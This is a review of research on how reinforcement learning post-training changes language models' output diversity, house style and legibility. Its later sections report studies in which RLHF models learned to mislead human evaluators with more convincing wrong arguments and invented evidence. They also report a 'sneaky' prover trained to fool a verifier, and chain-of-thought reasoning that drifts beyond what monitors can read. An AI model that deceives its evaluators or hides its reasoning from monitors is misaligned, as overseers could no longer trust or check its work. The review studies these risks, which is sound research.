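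When training did change the model's behaviour, it reduced diversity in some cases but not in others. One of the longer runs, which rewarded working code, raised the success rate on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the trained model's answers remained at least as varied overall as the base model's. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only 49 to 56% of the base model's semantic distance. The one that kept the least, trained with general rewards, also had the highest win rate against the base model, at 77%. But its Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so the size of the loss depends on the measure used.

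Results were less favourable for another model family. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with RLVR, using GRPO and a related algorithm called DAPO. They sampled 32 answers to each of 300 prompts at several points during training. Diversity of wording, meaning and logic fell steadily under both algorithms, although DAPO includes a feature meant to encourage exploration. Wording also became more uniform across prompts.

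These prompts came from the training set, whereas Karouzos and colleagues used separate test tasks. That explains only part of the difference, because answers narrowed on unseen problems too, though less. Zhang and colleagues also counted three-word sequences of symbolic reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. RLVR applied to a base model can clearly reduce diversity, and the 93% for Olmo comes from one family of models and a particular set of runs. All the Olmo and Qwen models here have about 7 billion parameters, so these results don't show how much diversity larger commercial models lose at each stage.

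### Many attempts at the same problem

Much of the RLVR literature measures diversity through the success rate over several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model can get better at solving problems on a single attempt while getting worse at solving them at least once in many attempts. Suppose it solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%, because 256 attempts usually find even the rare solution. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@256 falls to 61%.

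Chen, Zheng and colleagues observed a milder version of this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics for 20 passes over the data, with eight attempts per problem. On two harder test sets, pass@1 rose from 37.3% after the fifth pass to 37.7% after the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The last 15 passes barely improved the model's success on a single attempt and made it less likely to find a solution within 256 attempts.

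They call this overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated *p* is 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can only make the model more reliable, by concentrating probability on solutions it already finds often. The estimate is rough, since a model with a true success rate of 1% still has about an 8% chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%. But the argument holds for most problems the model has sometimes solved, and these problems took up most of the training.

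This bears on whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. According to Chen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) took the fall in pass@*k* at high *k* as evidence that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. They then trained only on problems on which all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests, so the fall at high *k* depends partly on which problems developers keep training on and for how long.

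This kind of variety has practical value. In the Olmo experiment, the math-trained RL-Zero model and the final Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on one attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

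But pass@*k* measures only whether the model's answers are correct, not how it writes them. To multiply 15 by 12, one can add 150 and 30 or add 120 and 60. A model might use both methods but begin each solution with the same cheerful sentence and put the result in bold. Another might always add 150 and 30 but adapt its explanation for a child or an accountant. A fall in pass@*k* therefore doesn't show that a model's prose has become more uniform.

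In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, RLVR standardised the algebra more than the sentences around it. They had GPT-4o sort the recurring three-word sequences into symbolic steps, restatements of the problem and stock phrases such as "To solve this problem". The symbolic steps increased quickly during training, while the other two increased more slowly.

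## Do trained models share a recognisable style?

Tuned models do share a recognisable style. Researchers have found habits of grammar, vocabulary and plot that set tuned models from several companies apart from human writers and, for the most part, from base models. Each company's models also have habits of their own, particularly in punctuation and the names they give characters. It is harder to establish whether reinforcement learning causes any of this, because most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with a finished assistant.

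### Grammar

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 texts in six genres, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage, which had the same topic and genre as the first and usually the same writer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, both in a base version and a tuned version that Meta calls Instruct. After the researchers discarded refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

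In a count of 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, all four tuned models overused the same constructions. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as the end of "the ferry turned back, leaving the keeper alone", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used "that" clauses as subjects ("that the lamp had failed surprised nobody") 2.6 times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The result is dense prose with many nouns, even when the model is continuing a passage of casual speech. The Llama base models used most features at close to human rates. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones.

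Using only these features, a classifier identified which of the seven sources had written a passage 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the models' passages as human writing. The researchers also tested versions of the classifier on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. Accuracy fell sharply in this new genre, but versions trained on text from tuned models still did better than chance, while those trained on text from the Llama base models did not. Tuned models from different companies therefore share some grammatical habits.

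The task may exaggerate the difference between base and tuned models because it involves continuing a text, which is what pretraining teaches. The comparison also covers both SFT and preference training without separating their effects. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the style to "instruction tuning" in this broad sense and say the companies have not published enough detail to identify the cause more precisely.

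### Favourite words

GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers, "tapestry" 155 times and "intricate" 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Llama 3 70B Instruct overused some of the same words to a lesser degree, using "palpable" at 47 times the human rate and "camaraderie" at 24 times. The base models' overused words look accidental. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one passage repeated it 308 times.

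Models repeat phrases as well as words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use a wider range of both, and that models often use the same few transitions. The paper notes that repetition is not always a fault, since a writer may repeat a phrase for emphasis. But models seem to distribute their repetitions differently from people.

Some of this vocabulary has become more common in published science. According to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024, and "intricate" rose from 6.2 to 44.2. These increases suggest that many scientists were using chatbots, but they do not show why chatbots use these words so often.

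In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback could be the reason. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Instruct model used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its output than in the original human text of the second halves.

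In a second experiment, Juzek and Ward tested whether people share the preference. They had the Instruct model write many versions of 50 abstracts from keywords and discarded every version that contained any of 21 notorious words such as "delve". They then chose 30 pairs in which one version used many of the words from the first test and the other used few. Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people there, most of them in Africa. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices to analyse. The raters chose the version with more of the words from the first test 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

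Optimisation can magnify such a preference, as it did with the 60–40 split over plain prose and lists. Here the reward gap is only about 0.096, but if the reference model wrote both versions equally often, the optimal policy would write the one with more of these words 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02. This supports Juzek and Ward's proposed explanation that training entrenches a preference raters barely notice.

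The experiment does not show that this happened to Llama. The abstracts in each pair were matched for subject and length but written separately, so they differed in more than the chosen words. Meta's own raters may also have had different tastes. Juzek and Ward assume that SFT does not produce overused words because nobody had shown that it does, but SFT on another assistant's answers could also pass on that assistant's vocabulary.

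### Dashes and Markdown

Language models differ widely in how often they use em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of machine writing. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 tuned models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, ten per model in most cases. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 3.5, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Even the highest model rate was within the human range, so a high rate is weak evidence that a machine wrote a particular text.

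Freeburg also tested whether models would stop when asked. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words in a separate run with four models.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid Markdown | Also told to avoid em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The instruction against Markdown removed headings, lists and bold text from all four models' output. Some models kept using dashes, which the instruction did not mention. More surprisingly, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept using them after an explicit ban.

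Freeburg explains the dash habit as a remnant of Markdown. In this account, models learn from Markdown-heavy web text that dashes mark boundaries between ideas. When someone asks for plain prose, models drop the headings and bullets but keep the dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. RLHF then amplifies the habit because raters like prose that looks crisp and organised. The experiments measured how instructions affect dash use, but they did not test where the habit comes from. Freeburg did not count dashes in any training corpus or measure what raters prefer, and the paper mentions other possible sources, including nineteenth-century books and the dash's association with educated writing.

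Only one test compared a model before and after post-training, and its result counts against the claim that post-training amplifies em dash use. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used none in 9,241. The tuned version also produced fewer Markdown features, 5 compared with the base version's 28. Freeburg concludes that some companies' training amplifies the habit while Meta's suppresses it, and concedes that an explanation that fits both outcomes is hard to refute. The differences between companies suggest that post-training decisions matter, but these models also differ in their pretraining data, SFT examples and much else.

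### The same lighthouse keeper

Repetition is easier to see in fiction, which leaves a writer more freedom than an essay or an abstract does. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story in five slightly different ways, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of a set of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% and the word "keeper" in 48.1%. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

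The models resemble each other more in the settings they use than in the characters. The table gives occurrences per million words for each model and for a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B Think | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
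| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

All four models use "lighthouse" hundreds of times more often than the novelists do. But the name Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. A reader who saw a few stories from each model could learn to tell the models apart and still find their stories alike.

Olmo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the 11 words. The words are rare in the pretraining text, and only about 4% of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contain any of them. That share rises with each stage, from 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. But "lighthouse" occurs only about 10 times per million words in the post-training fiction, and Olmo uses it almost 200 times as often, so the model is not just copying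 the frequencies in its data.

Preference training could cause such a jump if lighthouse stories tended to be the preferred answers in their comparisons. Hamilton and Mimno's counts cannot test this because they cover only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, and the words may have been just as common in the rejected ones. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, both frequent in the post-training stories, and towards whatever seems safest, but they leave that question to future research. The bare prompts also give the models few details to build on, although Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more detailed requests.

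### Fiction at each stage of training

A second study of fiction used saved checkpoints, so it gives better evidence of when the style appears. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human-written stories at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model finish them: the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. Each version wrote five continuations for every cut.

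Li and colleagues measured how far the topic moves from one sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these steps by their average, so a higher number means a more uneven story. A human story may stay on one scene for several sentences and then jump to another, while a story that moves in equal steps has less rhythm. To measure style, the researchers used embeddings designed to ignore content, and calculated how much style varied across stories and how far the whole collection was from the human one. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

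| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, which suggests that much of its variety was erratic. SFT brought the variation down to roughly the human level, and DPO then roughly halved it. RLVR, the only stage that is strictly reinforcement learning, changed almost nothing. The model's five continuations of the same story also became more alike in style, mostly at the DPO stage. This suggests that preference data is a cause of uniformity in this model. The effect of SFT is less certain because the step from base to SFT also switched to the chat format.

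The clearest evidence of a house style is that the RLVR model, after reading 90% of a literary story, finished it in much the same style as an amateur one. In the original human endings, the stylistic distance between *New Yorker* fiction and the other two collections was as high as 0.61. In the model's continuations, the largest distance between any two collections was 0.01.

The pattern is less simple for emotion, where post-training moved the model from above the human level to below it, but closer to it overall. A classifier labelled each sentence in the *New Yorker* continuations, and conflict accounted for about 20% of sentences by people, 47% by the base model and 7.5% by the RLVR model. For surprise and curiosity, the figures were 21%, 33% and 13%. On conflict, the base model was therefore 27 points away from people and the RLVR model 12.5 points. Li and colleagues argue that post-training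 does more than restrain an overly emotional base model, because the tuned model ends up further from human writers than the base model was, but their own percentages do not support this.

Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. On the *New Yorker* stories, the share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity fell in all three families, from 55–68% to 33–39%. The human figure was 41%, so the change looks more like a correction towards the human level than a loss. The shift towards a narrower style was less consistent than in Olmo. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the continuations felt flat, and they say their measurements cannot identify which data or rewards caused the changes.

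### Similarity between companies

Models from rival companies also give similar answers when the question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared many models' answers to open-ended requests collected from real users. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver. Different models' answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Repeated answers from one model were usually even more similar, averaging above 0.8 on 79% of the requests.

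The researchers do not settle the cause, because companies publish too little about their training. Overlapping data, text from other companies' models and similar reward models could all contribute. The similarity scores reflect meaning as well as style.

An article in Scientific American, by contrast, stresses that each chatbot has an idiolect, a recognisable personal variety of language. Chatbots can have individual habits and still share a style. GPT-4o and Llama both overuse participial clauses, but GPT-4o uses words like "barely" and "nearly" more than people do, while Llama uses them less. One would expect both the shared style and the individual habits if companies train on similar data and then make different choices about feedback.

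### A result that points the other way

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that post-training does not cause the style at all. The study counted 24 features in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 released models. The features included headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature *f*, Mahapatra calculated an amplification ratio:

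$$\mathrm{AR}_M(f)=\frac{P_M(f)}{P_C(f)}$$

Here $P_M$ is the feature's rate in the model's outputs, and $P_C$ is its rate in a large collection of mostly human text. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. Averaging over the features gives one number per model, and four pairs of models allow a comparison of base and tuned versions.

| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
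| Olmo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but this does not mean that the two versions are equal. A p-value of 0.26 means that, if tuning had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about a quarter of the time. To show equality, a researcher would have to decide how small a difference counts as negligible and then show that the data rule out anything larger. These data do not come close, since the average ratio rose nearly fivefold and went up in three of the four pairs. With only four pairs, a test that counted only the direction of change could not have reached the usual 5% threshold even if the ratio had risen in all of them, because all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

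A single feature can also distort the average ratio. The tuned Olmo model had a ratio of about 2,097 for headers, which accounts for roughly 87 of its average of 104.6. The header ratio is so high largely because of the choice of comparison text. Mahapatra compared Olmo with a sample of its own pretraining data, in which headers were about 800 times rarer than in the Pile, the collection used for most of the other models. Measured against the Pile, the same outputs would have a header ratio of about 2.6. When one feature can vary this much, a test on the average will miss most real changes in the others. The paper does not name the test behind its p-values.

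Mahapatra argues more convincingly that part of the apparent AI style comes from genre. Every prompt in the study asked for an expository essay, on topics such as remote work or renewable energy, and such essays contain more headings and fewer ellipses than the web as a whole. This difference, which Mahapatra calls context shift, could explain why base models also had high ratios, and why a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest ratio for "delve into". Genre cannot explain the results of Reinhart and colleagues, who compared each model's text with the next passage of the same human text and still found a large difference between base and tuned models.

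To see whether training could reduce the divergence, Mahapatra trained four small models, with 410 million parameters each, from scratch. Three of them received a bonus for spreading probability over more tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}-\lambda H$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, *H* is the entropy of the model's predictions, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Training lowers the total, so a larger λ pushes the model towards less predictable text.

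| λ | Average ratio | Distinct-4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.282 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.406 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.696 | 239.3 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.803 | 786.5 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A score of 48 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely tokens. Mahapatra recommends λ = 5, which gave the most varied four-word sequences (measured by distinct-4) and an average ratio closer to 1 than the model without the bonus. But λ = 0.1 brought the ratio even closer to 1 with little increase in perplexity, while λ = 5 raised perplexity sixteenfold. Random words would also score well on distinct-4, and nobody read the outputs to check that they made sense. An average ratio near 1 is not reassuring either, because a model that doubled its use of half the features and never used the other half would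 average exactly 1. Mahapatra applied the bonus during pretraining, so the experiment does not show how reward training affects style.

### Effects on users' own writing

A shared style matters more if it spreads to the people who use the models. In a study with human participants, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that, compared with essays people wrote alone, essays written with a model had about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Impersonal arguments replaced the writers' arguments from personal experience. Even when asked for only minimal revisions to existing essays, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%, while people who revised essays themselves typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%.

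Padmakumar and He (2024) come closest to linking such effects to a stage of training. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, they had people write argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Essays by different people became more similar when they wrote with InstructGPT, but not when they wrote with GPT-3. The added similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text, while the text people wrote themselves stayed as varied. InstructGPT had gone through SFT as well as RLHF, so the experiment shows an effect of post-training as a whole.

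Models can also make people's writing more uniform when they only polish it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro improve 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers, all from before ChatGPT's release, using prompts that did not ask for any particular style. The texts kept almost all of their meaning (87% of the similarity scores between original and rewritten texts were above 0.95), but their styles became more alike. All three models were finished assistants, so the study does not show how much of this effect comes from reinforcement learning.

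## Does reward training make writing harder to understand?

Early RLHF models beat plain GPT-3 in overall preference comparisons, and they also beat the SFT model in the summaries that Kirk and colleagues tested. These wins are only indirect evidence that the writing became easier to understand.

A newer comparison has the same limitation. DeepSeek built the assistants V3 and R1 on the same base model, and R1's training included long RL runs as well as SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report, gives R1 a win rate of 87.6% and V3 70.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-corrected test on general instructions. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the rates were 92.3% and 85.5%. The AI judge saw only R1's final answers, not the reasoning before them. R1 also tied for first in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on human votes. People are unlikely to vote for answers they can't follow,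 so these results count against a general collapse in clarity. A smaller loss could still go unnoticed if the answers also became more accurate.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

Clear writing also lets readers notice its errors. A reward model fitted to human judgements gives high scores to answers that look right to people, so a language model can raise its score by making wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens under an ordinary RLHF procedure.

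Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, either a task-specific one trained on human judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They also trained a coding model to write Python programs, rewarding it if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

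They then recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output. The table shows the results before and after RLHF.

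| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, although the models' accuracy hardly improved. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems they failed can't explain the rise. Carelessness probably doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on those written before RLHF.

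RLHF changed the text differently in the two tasks. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable, which may make them easier to read but makes them harder to check. The incorrect programs became less readable, with fewer helper functions (small, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

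Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the original study used an ordinary RLHF procedure. In the code for the passage task, they found that the model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, while the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

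Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original result to the missing text, but their control experiment only partly supports this. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, the new model learned little, yet its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the switch of model or the added reasoning must have contributed to the rest of the difference.

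The replication covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Evaluators in the original experiment did make errors, but neither the model nor its reward had the information needed to get the answer right. Developers would try to avoid this situation, although it can arise whenever raters lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. The programming result may be due to the 384-token limit on each program, which Chandna and colleagues suggest encouraged dense code.

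A control experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the reward was responsible. Models rewarded for true correctness became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than those of models trained on the flawed rewards.

### Solutions written for a grader

Rewarding only correctness can cause a different problem, a loss of clarity, because the grader doesn't check how clear the solution is. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran the experiment that most directly links the two, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They lightly fine-tuned a model from the GPT-4 family on mathematical text, including human-written proofs, then trained it with PPO on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for reaching the right answer.

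The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not solve consistently, where a reader most needs to spot mistakes.

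The contractors compared the same model at different points in one RL run, so neither SFT nor a change of base model can explain the result. However, readers with more than 45 seconds might have coped better, and school arithmetic is very different from the essays and emails that most users read. A correctness reward can make solutions harder to read and still be safer than a reward for plausibility, so the result need not conflict with that of Wen and colleagues. Their correctness reward did relatively little to mislead people compared with a flawed reward, while Kirchner and colleagues compared their trained model with its own starting point.

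To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the prover, plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, incorrect ones that do the same. Each round begins by training a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including some from the provers of earlier rounds. RL then trains the prover with the reward

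$$R=\begin{cases}s\,v & \text{if } v>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *v* is the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score for the model's other attempts at the same problem in that role. The sign *s* is +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 otherwise. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average gets a reward of 0.5, and an incorrect one with the same score gets −0.5. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, so the prover isn't rewarded for correctness alone. A weak verifier is more likely to give a high score to a solution whose steps it can follow.

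The sneaky role is meant to keep the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution because it looks tidy, the sneaky prover will produce more like it, and the next verifier will train on those solutions. The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds.

Although no people took part in the process, contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training progressed. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the starting model's. The helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

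The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times weaker than that, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The method also requires problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to tasks such as writing a cover letter. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could stay readable without losing accuracy by reasoning in one text and writing its justification for the reader in another.

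### Reasoning that nobody scores

Reasoning models write a long reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers often leave this text out of the reward, so nothing in the reward keeps it readable.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, with RL directly from the base model. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was enclosed in markers. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to the base model.

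For R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a language-consistency reward during RL:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek tested a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the prompt's language, training a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more in its reasoning as training continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The comparison shows that RL can make reasoning drift, and that a simple extra reward can prevent one kind of drift with little loss in performance.

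The language reward can't detect nonsense written in the right language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Every word is English, so the reward would give both lines a full score. It would give a lower score to text that switches languages, even though a bilingual reader may have no trouble with it.

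Sullivan and Koller also offer a theory of such drift. They define it as the divergence of the model π from human language, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The distributions cover both the reasoning and the answer. RLVR with an answer-only reward provably permits unlimited drift, because the reasoning can change without lowering the reward. SFT limits drift by pulling the model towards a fixed set of examples. These results concern what training allows, so a particular RL run may not drift at all.

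They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that readable reasoning may be incompatible with top performance. The proof does not support so strong a conclusion, because their definition counts increased accuracy as drift, even if every sentence the model writes is perfectly clear. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly like them except that it makes fewer mistakes. If the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts, its drift is 0.37. At one mistake in a million, the drift is 1.06, and it grows without limit as mistakes become rarer.

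Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, using either SFT on worked solutions or RLVR. Three other small models then predicted the trained model's answer from the first part of each solution, without the question. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR solutions were harder to follow than the SFT ones, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

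Sullivan and Koller explain the exception by noting that the base Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, so RLVR mostly taught it to stop after answering. They think drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. This fits the results, but three models are too few to establish it. The SFT models also had worked solutions to imitate, while the RLVR models had none, so the experiment shows that good examples make reasoning clearer than RLVR does, but not that RLVR made reasoning less clear than the base model's.

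### How readable are released models' reasoning texts?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind scored the reasoning of five released models on difficult problems that the models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each text from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained all the steps the user would need to reach the answer). Average legibility scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum. DeepSeek R1 scored 99.2%, although it occasionally switched to Chinese.

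These results suggest that severe illegibility was rare in released models in 2025, at least when they answered correctly. But the rater was a strong language model. Emmons and colleagues tested the rater by damaging good reasoning in known ways, such as replacing words with nonsense, and its scores dropped. This shows that the rater can detect gibberish, but not that it gives lower scores to passages a strong model can follow and an ordinary reader can't.

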